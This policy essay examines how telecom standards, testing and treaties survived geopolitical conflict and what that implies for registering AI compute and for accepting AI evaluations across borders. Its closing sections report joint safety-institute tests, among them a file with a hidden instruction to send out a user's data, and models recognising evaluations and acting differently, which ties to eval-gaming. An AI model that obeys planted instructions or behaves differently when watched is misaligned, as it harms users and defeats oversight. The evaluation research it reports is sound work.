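The equipment maker first assesses its own methods against the scheme's security requirements. A GSMA-appointed auditor then examines how the company designs, writes, tests and releases its software, and how it deals with vulnerabilities reported later. The auditor looks for evidence, such as records of code reviews, that engineers follow the written procedures. Checking every product would take too long, so GSMA's *NESAS Audit Guidelines* (2023) provides for sampling product lines. It also distinguishes full audits from interim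 ones.

Next, the maker of a particular product, such as a base station, declares that it built the product under the audited procedures. A laboratory, which must have ISO 17025 accreditation, checks the evidence for that declaration and runs 3GPP's security tests. Some of these scan for network connections that the maker has not documented, and others send malformed messages to see whether the equipment crashes. The GSMA publishes the results but says it does not certify the company or the product. Operators and governments have to decide whether the results are good enough.

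The audit is useful because a product test covers only one version of the software, and the maker will release many more. Good procedures make the next version more likely to be sound, but they are indirect evidence. A careful company can still write faulty code, and an auditor who looks at a sample may miss something that a few employees want to hide.

Commercial interests are another weakness. The maker hires the laboratory directly (GSMA, 2023), so the laboratory has a reason to keep its customer happy. Accreditation and the GSMA's power to authorise laboratories work against this. The scheme has also had few auditors. NCC Group (2026), a British security company that has just renewed its role, was one of only two when it was appointed in 2022.

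One argument for a single scheme is that it would save staff time. GSMA's *Why technical standards and policies go hand in hand* reports that one operator's security team spent 80 per cent of its time on compliance tasks instead of responding to incidents. This is one anecdote from an association that lobbies for lighter rules, but overlapping audits do take time from people who could be fixing problems.

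By August 2020, Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and ZTE had all completed the process assessment, according to Converge Digest's *GSMA advances its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2020). Competitors from Europe and China had accepted the same questions and auditors. But several governments were restricting Huawei's equipment by then. They worried less about how Huawei wrote its software than about what the Chinese government might order it to do, which an audit of its procedures can't reveal.

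## Did shared rules survive sanctions and political conflict?

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei, then one of the largest contributors to 3GPP, and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to send listed organisations any goods, software or technology covered by US export controls. In export law, "technology" includes unpublished know-how, so a Qualcomm engineer who explained a design to a Huawei engineer in a corridor might have broken the law.

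### Huawei and the export rules

US export controls exempt published information, and 3GPP posts its meeting documents on a public website, so formal contributions carried fairly little legal risk. But engineers also settle disagreements in private conversations and unpublished drafts, and some other standards bodies keep their meetings closed. The Commerce Department's first temporary licence allowed work with Huawei on 5G standards. In August 2019 the department dropped that permission and issued general advice, which left each company to judge what its engineers could say.

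Many companies reacted cautiously. The IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standard, briefly stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. American companies complained that their engineers were holding back in standards meetings while Huawei's participated as before. In April 2020 six senators, including the China hawks Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton, urged the government to confirm that Americans could take part in 5G standards work.

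In June 2020, 13 months after it put Huawei on the Entity List, the department issued a rule that let companies disclose less-sensitive technology to Huawei without a licence if they were helping to write a standard. In September 2022 it extended the exemption to every organisation on the list and added software and some encryption. A further rule in July 2024 reduced the standards work that the export controls cover, so that legal worries would not keep American companies out of that work.

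American policy towards Huawei remained strict despite these exemptions. In May 2020, a month before the first one, the same department had moved to stop foreign factories from using American equipment to make Huawei's chips. Withholding chips hurt Huawei, though American suppliers also lost sales. But when American companies stayed silent in a working group, the harm fell mainly on them, because Huawei's proposals went forward anyway and they would later have to build to the resulting standard and perhaps pay royalties on it.

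The episode suggests that governments should write an exemption for standards work into sanctions from the start. The 2022 exemption applies to work on standards that participants intend to publish, like mobile specifications. It would be a poor fit for an AI safety test that had to stay secret, such as one that measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. This limit already matters in practice because the US added Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, to the Entity List in January 2025.

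### China's own Wi-Fi security

Sixteen years before Huawei's listing, China tried to replace part of a shared standard by law. In 2001, researchers had published a way to recover the secret key in Wi-Fi's original security method by listening to enough traffic. China developed an alternative called WAPI, in which a server checks the digital certificates of both the laptop and the Wi-Fi access point before the two can connect.

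In 2003 the Chinese government made WAPI compulsory for wireless network products sold in China, with a final deadline of 1 June 2004. WAPI used a secret cipher, which the government shared with only about two dozen Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of those companies, often a competitor, and reveal technical details of its own products.

Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China when the WAPI rule took effect. In March 2004 the American secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice-premiers. They could also point to world trade rules, under which countries are expected to base technical requirements on international standards where suitable ones exist. At trade talks in April, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely and to take WAPI to international standards bodies.

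In 2006 the national members of the International Organization for Standardization and its sister body for electrical standards also rejected WAPI, and approved the IEEE's own fix for Wi-Fi security instead. Chinese delegates accused the IEEE of unfair tactics. China proposed WAPI again a few years later but withdrew it in 2011.

But the Chinese government still controlled which phones could be sold in the country. The first iPhone officially sold there, in October 2009, had no Wi-Fi. By then regulators had begun to approve phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and Apple's 2010 version supported both. China could impose WAPI at home but could not persuade the rest of the world to use it, as had also happened with its 3G technology, TD-SCDMA.

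The international standard survived because Chinese factories needed foreign chips and foreign companies wanted Chinese customers. Each side could hurt the other, and they compromised by adding some software to each phone. Commercial pressure, rather than engineers' judgment of technical merit, settled the dispute. China's complaint about the original Wi-Fi security was sound, but the IEEE finished fixing the problem in the same month that China's rule would have taken effect, which removed the best technical reason for a separate standard.

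### Who may test a phone?

Testing has fared worse. The United States has no mutual recognition agreement with China, but it had long accepted suitably accredited Chinese laboratories. Most electronics factories are in China, and testing a prototype nearby is quicker. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, has said that about 75 per cent of American electronics are tested in China.

On 22 May 2025 the FCC voted unanimously to stop recognising laboratories and certification bodies that are owned, controlled or directed by organisations it considers security risks, including companies on several American government blacklists. In September it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories with links to the Chinese government. The May ban affects far less than three-quarters of testing, because many laboratories in China are private or belong to Western testing companies. But the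 FCC also asked for comments on excluding every laboratory in a "foreign adversary" country, which would affect nearly all of that testing.

Manufacturers objected that laboratories elsewhere could not take over so much work quickly, and that shipping prototypes abroad would delay products and raise their cost. The FCC replied that a laboratory under a hostile government's influence might pass equipment it should fail, or misuse what it learns about a design before the product goes on sale.

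Random retesting would partly address the FCC's first worry, whoever owns the laboratories. A second laboratory can repeat a measurement of transmitting power, so retesting would expose many false results. It would do less about hidden surveillance functions, but moving the same radio tests to the United States wouldn't find those either. The better argument for the ban is that the United States depends heavily on a rival for tests that every new phone must pass. That dependence is a reason to build laboratories elsewhere before barring the existing ones.

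Governments have been even stricter about network equipment. In July 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The FCC stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment in November 2022, and Congress has provided almost $5 billion to help smaller American operators replace the equipment they already had from the two companies.

Governments could ban Huawei's base stations without abandoning the 3GPP specifications, which Ericsson's and Nokia's stations also followed. Following the shared specifications did not protect Huawei from the bans, but it made them easier to carry out. Operators had to pay for new equipment, but their customers could keep their phones because the replacement stations used the same radio signals.

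### The Dubai treaty of 2012

The ITU has a second treaty, less important than the Radio Regulations. The International Telecommunication Regulations set general principles for services that cross borders, such as how operators account for international calls. Governments wrote them in 1988, when most telephone companies were national monopolies, and met in Dubai in December 2012 to update them.

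By then much of the world's communication had moved to the internet, which governments had never run through the ITU. Engineers write its main technical standards in open groups, and ICANN, a private non-profit, coordinates website names. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have more authority over the internet. A Russian-led proposal for this leaked during the conference, and its sponsors withdrew it after an outcry.

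The final text was milder and explicitly excluded content from the treaty's scope, but it had new articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages. The United States and its allies feared that governments would use these to justify inspecting and blocking what people sent, since a network can't easily identify spam without looking at messages. They also objected to a separate, non-binding resolution that encouraged the ITU to play a part in internet policy. The chair had declared it adopted late one night after asking delegates to show their support, and some hadn't realised they were deciding anything.

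The conference finally split over a line in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunications services. Iran called for a vote, and the line passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The American delegation then announced that it would not sign. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so on the last day and 55 did not, including the United States, Japan, Australia and most of Europe.

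The new treaty took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted it, while the others remained bound by the 1988 version. International calls kept connecting because operators by then relied mainly on commercial contracts. The countries that refused to sign lost almost nothing, which made it easy to refuse. The two sides also disagreed on principle, like those in Krasner's study of radio broadcasting, so better compromise wording might only have hidden the dispute.

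### Doha, November 2026

The ITU faced the same dispute at its plenipotentiary conference, the four-yearly meeting that sets its priorities and elects its leaders, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The location was uncertain for a time. *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026), from the RCC, the regional body for former Soviet states, describes an emergency session in August on whether the security situation in the Gulf allowed the conference to take place there.

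CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the ITU's 194 members attended the Doha conference and 158 signed the Final Acts. That is 88 per cent of those present, compared with 62 per cent of eligible delegations in Dubai. The comparison somewhat favours Doha, because the conference there dealt largely with elections and resolutions, which require less of a government than a new treaty does.

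Members also re-elected the American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of the 173 votes cast (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*, 2026). She first won the post in 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when she beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. Koh told the Senate that both Trump administrations and the Biden administration had supported her campaigns for ITU posts. The second Trump administration took the United States out of the World Health Organization in January 2026 but kept it in the ITU. In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States asked the Doha conference to leave the ITU's constitution and convention unchanged, citing the stability of those texts.

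Governments still disagreed about the internet. Some wanted to reopen negotiations on the regulations that had split the Dubai conference, while others wanted to end the long-running review of them. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that African countries submitted an amendment on the review two days before the Doha conference opened. The European Union arrived with a mandate to defend the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions with governments (Council of the EU's *Proponowane podejście UE w związku z konferencją pełnomocników Międzynarodowego Związku Telekomunikacyjnego 2026* (2026)). Similar arguments had come up at the previous conference, in Bucharest. After that conference, USCIB, an American business association, was pleased that US negotiators had held off larger changes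 to a resolution on internet networks. The ITU's closing announcement in Doha did not explain how members had resolved the new proposals.

### What the AI resolution allows

The ITU's work on AI is based on Resolution 214, which members adopted in Bucharest in 2022. The resolution grew out of a European draft and one from Canada and the United States, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). Under the adopted text, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), the organisation should, "within its mandate and core competencies", continue studies, information-sharing and training on AI that makes telecommunications more efficient, and encourage the kind of networks that AI services need. The secretary-general must coordinate this work, cooperate with other UN agencies and report to the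 ITU Council every year.

The resolution acknowledges that AI brings "opportunities and challenges" for telecommunications, but sets no rules for dealing with the challenges. It does not authorise the ITU to limit what a model can do, inspect a developer, keep a register of computing power or decide whether a model is safe to release.

A second resolution added technical standards to the ITU's work on AI. Australia, Canada and the United States proposed in *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024) that the ITU's Standardization Sector work on AI "in support of telecommunications". Members adopted a resolution on the subject that year. The secretary-general's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* now lists standards and policy alongside training and practical uses of AI, and mentions a request for more money.

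By 2026 the United States had hardened its position. Its proposal to amend Resolution 214 went the furthest of six, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece on CircleID by the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski. The US proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. Rutkowski, who wants to keep the existing text, calls the other five proposals modest. They came from African, Arab and European countries, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

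ITU members agreed on AI priorities in Doha. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists secure and interoperable use of AI, support for international AI standards that make networks more efficient and resilient, and training for developing countries. None of these gives the ITU authority over how companies build or release frontier models. Only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, so the public can't yet check how much of the American amendment survived.

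### Insulation or self-interest?

One explanation for why so much telecom cooperation survived is that technical work is insulated from politics. Engineers share training and vocabulary, can test most of their disagreements, and often meet the same people for decades. Radio conferences are good evidence for this view. In November 2015, a year and a half after Russia annexed Crimea, governments responded to the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 by agreeing on frequencies that let satellites track airliners. Russia and Ukraine still belong to the same radio treaty, although wartime jamming has broken some of its rules.

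The other explanation, that cooperation lasts only while each power gains from it, fits more of the cases. Measuring a phone's transmitting power is at least as technical as designing its signals, but the United States excluded Chinese laboratories from that work while making special rules so that its engineers could stay in meetings with Huawei. If being technical were enough to protect work from politics, both kinds of cooperation should have survived. The United States can replace Chinese laboratories with American ones, at some expense, but it has no substitute for 3GPP while the rest of the world builds phones to 3GPP's specifications.

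Self-interest doesn't automatically protect participation in shared standards work, however. American companies lost influence for a year because their government had not considered standards work when it listed Huawei. The organisations' rules also mattered. 3GPP published its documents, so the Commerce Department could exempt its work without giving Huawei anything secret. If 3GPP had worked in private, the government might have feared leaks more than it valued staying.

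Radio allocation and mobile specifications have held up best, because a country that abandons them still has to deal with other countries' signals and phones. The shared Wi-Fi standard also survived, though it took a trade confrontation to preserve it. Trust in equipment and laboratories broke down once governments decided that a supplier's nationality mattered more than its test results. There were few shared rules on internet content to begin with, because governments had never agreed on how much control a state should have over what its citizens read and send.

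## Could computing power be registered and shared out like spectrum?

Governments that agree on little else still divide up radio frequencies, and in principle they could also divide up the computing power used to train AI models. Negotiators can express a limit on either resource as a number. But the two resources behave differently in use, so each tool for managing spectrum would have a different effect if applied to computing power.

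### Chips and frequencies

Two companies can't both fully use the same chip at once, just as two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. But a company that switches on 100,000 chips in Texas does not slow down a data centre in Shanghai. At most, it raises the price of chips and electricity.

The amount of spectrum never changes, though better equipment fits more traffic into it. Factories make more AI chips every year, and each generation is faster, so a fixed quantity of today's chips would soon be a small share of all AI computing power. States control spectrum and license it to users, whereas companies own most AI chips outright, and a government may not know who has them.

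The most important difference is that an unauthorised transmitter disturbs other stations, whose operators complain, while an unauthorised training run disturbs no one's computing.

Compute is still the most popular target for AI rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and computing operations can be counted. The number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, however. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that some researchers stress that this is an observed pattern and not a scientific law.

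### One training run in numbers

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of full speed. Together they perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A 90-day training run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

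The run passes the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ after 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. Other proposals use very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. The strictest of the four is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

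| Threshold | Operations | Time for this cluster to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins under the draft treaty | 10²² | 4 minutes |
| Draft treaty bans training | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| EU presumes a systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2.9 days |
| US reporting rule of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | 29 days |
| Highest ban among the eight plans | 10²⁷ | 289 days |

If the company splits the work among 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, each site performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than a third of the EU threshold. The model is still over the threshold, because the EU counts all the training behind it, wherever that takes place. But each site draws only about one megawatt, so it is much easier to overlook than a single site with 100,000 chips, which would draw about 100 megawatts.

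Splitting a run makes training less efficient, because the sites must keep exchanging results over slower connections. It is uncertain how large this loss will remain. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but frontier models are far larger.

Better algorithms weaken a threshold even when nobody is trying to evade it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many of the same chips would then produce an equally capable model in 90 days.

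| Years from now | If the need falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | Fewer than one |

The run would drop below the EU threshold after a little over three years at the slower rate, or about ten months at the faster one. A government that kept its limit at a fixed number of operations would therefore permit more dangerous models every year.

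### What would each spectrum tool become?

Satellite operators want to be in the ITU's frequency register because later operators must then respect their assignments. An entry in a register of AI chips would give the owner no such protection, and would let rivals and regulators find out where the chips are. Governments would have to give owners a reason to register, for instance by letting manufacturers deliver new chips only to registered sites.

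Seven of the eight plans include a register of chip locations. A partial precedent is the Biden administration's 2023 order that companies report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about the size of the one in the example, if the clusters had fast enough internal connections. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks it showed that officials can run such a scheme, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade it. The EU also relies on developers' own figures. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

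Governments could also require advance notice of large training runs, as they do for satellites. Unlike a satellite filing, which lets engineers work out whether the signals would interfere with their own systems, a training notice can't be used to predict what the finished model will be able to do. A notice would therefore help only if somebody had the power to respond, and four of the eight plans require an authority to approve large runs before they begin. Notices would also have to be confidential, because they would tell competitors when to expect a new model.

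A treaty on computing power would need rules like those against "paper satellites" only if registration gave a country something valuable. If the treaty shared out a global limit according to planned capacity, governments would have a reason to register data centres that nobody had the money to build. A milestone rule could reduce each claim to a multiple of the chips installed. It should count chips whether or not they are in use, because otherwise owners would run pointless calculations to protect their share.

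Under most limits, though, states would be tempted to declare too little computing power. Barnett expects that some states might stockpile chips before restrictions begin, much as satellite operators rushed to launch before others could take their places. It is at least easy to check that chips are idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so inspectors who see them stacked on a table know they aren't in use.

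Reserving compute for poorer states would be harder than reserving orbital positions. An orbital position can sit empty for 30 years and still be available, but somebody has to buy chips, and they become obsolete even if nobody uses them. A "reservation" of compute would in effect be a gift of chips or a shared data centre. A gift is riskier because the giver can't be sure how the recipient will use the chips. In a shared data centre, poorer countries could use chips remotely, and the operators could cut off anyone who misused them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common purpose.

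Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, its rules required it to charge every country the same price, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poorer ones paid less too. Those price cuts also helped to end rich countries' support for the organisation.

An aggregate limit on compute would also work differently from one on satellite power. Signals from several constellations add up at a dish whether or not their owners cooperate, but ten companies that each train a model with 10²⁵ operations do not produce a model trained with 10²⁶. A threshold for each training run therefore tracks the danger more closely than a global total does. A cap on the total would still limit what a government could do if it broke the agreement and seized every chip in the country, and two of the eight plans include caps on chip production. But governments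 would have to divide the total between countries, and Krasner expected state power to decide that kind of bargaining.

### What could inspectors find?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing. To rule out undeclared computing, inspectors must find any hidden data centres and account for all the capacity of known ones. They could estimate how much computing a known data centre did from its chips and electricity use, then subtract the work its owner declared.

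This "compute accounting" leaves a margin of error. If inspectors could measure the use of the 100,000-chip cluster only to within 5 per cent, the uncertainty over 90 days would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a training run above the EU threshold to go undetected.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Small or disguised sites, and what any site computes |
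| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Whether the user is an AI data centre or a smelter |
| Sales records | Who bought most chips | Smuggled chips |
| Timed signals | How far away a chip could be | What the chip computes |
| Repeating part of a declared run | A false description of that run | Runs that nobody declared |
| Counters built into chips | How much each chip computes | Older chips without counters |
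| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans that many employees know about | Small, loyal teams |

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the smaller ones, though there were only four. The cooling units at a 1,000-chip site look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal one with 100,000 chips, but they don't rule it out.

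Sales records cover more chips but give less information about where they are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it identified held only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters like the one in the example.

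To locate a chip, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem closer unless something nearer to the server can answer in its place. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

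Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for chips to stop smuggling to China. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

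The bill would let the Commerce Department choose inspections instead. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" inspections, so an owner could move smuggled chips before the auditors came. Negotiators may include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text is due this month. Even then, it would apply only to chips that leave the United States, so it would help enforce American export controls without giving China any way to monitor American data centres.

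Checking what chips compute is harder than locating them. A register that lists only the type and size of each job would be fairly easy to falsify. A stronger version would keep snapshots of the model during training, along with the data and settings, so that inspectors could repeat a sample of the work and check that the results match. The inspectors would need computers that both sides trusted, and the developer would need assurance that nobody could copy the model.

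Engineers have begun to build such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which reruns declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site that a government-funded team tries to defeat. These first tests are useful, but a rack holds a tiny fraction of the chips in a frontier cluster. Harack and colleagues think states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Counters built into chips may take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years before enough data centres have the new chips.

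### Can the scheme survive its critics?

Armed forces will want to keep their data centres secret. Radio negotiators faced the same demand and left states largely free to run military stations as they choose. A compute treaty could let inspectors count the chips that enter a military site without seeing what the chips are used for. The loophole would grow with the number of exempt chips. Even 10,000 chips could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations every 90 days, three times the EU threshold.

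Rising efficiency is a more basic problem. Governments can keep lowering the threshold as efficiency rises, but they would eventually have to monitor small businesses and perhaps home computers. Barnett therefore describes an agreement that also restricts research on better algorithms and on training across many sites. Radio treaties have never needed to restrict research on better radios. States might check compliance by interviewing researchers, but this would be intrusive and would fail once AI systems could do the research themselves.

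Training thresholds also don't count inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks, and the existing threshold laws attach no duties to it. Models can often do better if they reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ operations in training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer uses more computing for inference.

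Extending the rules to inference would be difficult, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. The model's files fit on an ordinary hard drive, so no inspector could be sure that a government had deleted every copy. This is a strong reason to act before a dangerous model exists. Large-scale inference would still require many chips, so monitoring large clusters would catch some of it.

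Limits based on present holdings would also keep today's leading AI countries ahead. Developing countries objected to this with satellite positions, and China would probably object to it with chips. A compute agreement could set a date for renegotiating the shares, as Intelsat's founders did. But the United States wanted other countries to join Intelsat's network, and it has less need for China to join an AI agreement that protects China's share of chips.

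Controlling chips remotely would make the distrust worse. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing a digital licence. A government that controlled the licences could switch off another country's data centres in a trade dispute. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger, but Ansari considers shared control over training speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

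The best reply to several of these objections is that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Three companies make the special memory the chips need. Radio has no such bottleneck, since a hobbyist can build a transmitter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could use existing means to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Tracking would work however small the sites became, and inspectors would only have to search for chips made before it began.

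That conclusion is about technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside legal and commercial obstacles and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The bottleneck also lies mostly in countries friendly to the United States, which already uses it against China. This gives China a strong incentive to build its own supply chain rather than accept foreign control over one it doesn't have. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that American and Chinese negotiators left chip export controls out of their September talks on AI incidents.

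### Compute and the five conditions

Compute comes closer to meeting the measurement condition for a durable agreement than to meeting any of the other four. Governments can count chips and operations almost as objectively as they measure watts. They would still argue about how many operations are dangerous, as they argued about how much 5G leakage a weather satellite can tolerate.

Whether inspecting computing power would expose secrets depends on what inspectors ask for. The number of chips at a commercial site is not very sensitive, and outsiders can already estimate it for the largest sites. But the code and data in a training run are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and methods for checking them without exposing them are still experimental. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), a joint paper by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, says that more research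 and testing are needed to find arrangements both countries would accept. IFP, an American policy institute, wants the two governments to use their new dialogue to prepare verification measures together.

Computing power is hard to monitor, and a country that left an agreement would face no automatic penalty. The other members could refuse to sell it new chips, which would hurt a country that relies on imports, but the chips it already had would keep working for years. The threat would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and would matter less to China as its own chip industry improves.

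Compute thresholds would have to be revised much more often than radio rules. Even at the slower estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 81 in the four years between two World Radiocommunication Conferences. Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals to review thresholds every year or even every couple of months. Governments would have to delegate those decisions to a technical body, and they have rarely let an international body change limits on their most valuable industries that often.

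A register of new chips and large clusters is therefore much more realistic than a verified limit on training. It could use sales records, factory tracking and location checks, and governments wouldn't first have to agree on which models are too dangerous. The later it starts, the less useful it will be, because inspectors may have to find every chip sold before then.

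## Could AI evaluations be accepted across borders like phone tests?

A register of chips would show who could train a powerful model, but governments would still need evaluations to find out what the finished model can do. Each government could test every model itself or accept another country's results, as the United States accepts a German laboratory's measurements of a phone. Accepting foreign results would spare developers from opening their models to a dozen agencies.

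### What a phone test takes for granted

A foreign laboratory's measurement of a phone's transmitting power is easy to trust, partly because of what the laboratory is measuring. The table compares that measurement with an evaluation of whether an AI model behaves safely.

| What the test relies on | A phone's transmitting power | An AI model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A written requirement | 3GPP specifies a target for each band | Governments share no text on what a model must never do |
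| A measurable limit | Usually 2 decibels either way | Reviewers disagree about whether an action was harmful |
| The same behaviour outside the laboratory | The amplifier works the same way in both places | The model may recognise a test and act differently |
| A stable version | The hardware stays the same for years | Developers change models, instructions and tools within months |

Ordinary products have also behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and to clean their exhaust fully only during the test. Its engineers had to write that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

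### What the joint tests found

The closest thing to an international system of AI testing laboratories is a group of government institutes that formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the group. China is not a member.

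Members have published three joint exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third and largest tested agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Every member except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

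Half of that exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as inventing an identity and applying for a social security number with it. Others were harmless but led the model to a file containing a hidden instruction to send someone the user's data. The larger model passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14 to 35 per cent.

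These figures measure more than safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools badly. In one category the smaller model scored 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that it was just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, in which case its safety score would fall as its Farsi improved.

People read the transcripts and decided whether the agent had passed, and they sometimes disagreed. For example, they had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two other AI models also judged each transcript. Their verdicts differed from the human one in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

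In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two openly available models on hacking puzzles. They agreed on a common set-up, then each varied different settings. Even with the set-up fixed, each model had mixed results on about half of a set of 79 puzzles, solving them in some of its ten attempts and failing in others. Raising the setting that controls randomness from its lowest to its highest tested value cut one model's average score by about 39 per cent. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts.

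Neither half shows how much two competent laboratories' results would differ if they tested the same model independently. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, so differences between languages reflect the translation and the reviewers' habits as well as the model's behaviour. The statistical analysis of the hacking tests accounted for settings such as tools and prompts, but not for which laboratory ran them. A government would want to know how much results vary between laboratories before relying on a foreign one. The Network could measure this by giving several members the same model and protocol and keeping their results separate until all had finished, as accredited laboratories in other fields regularly do.

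### When a model suspects a test

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published results from its pre-release tests of models. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

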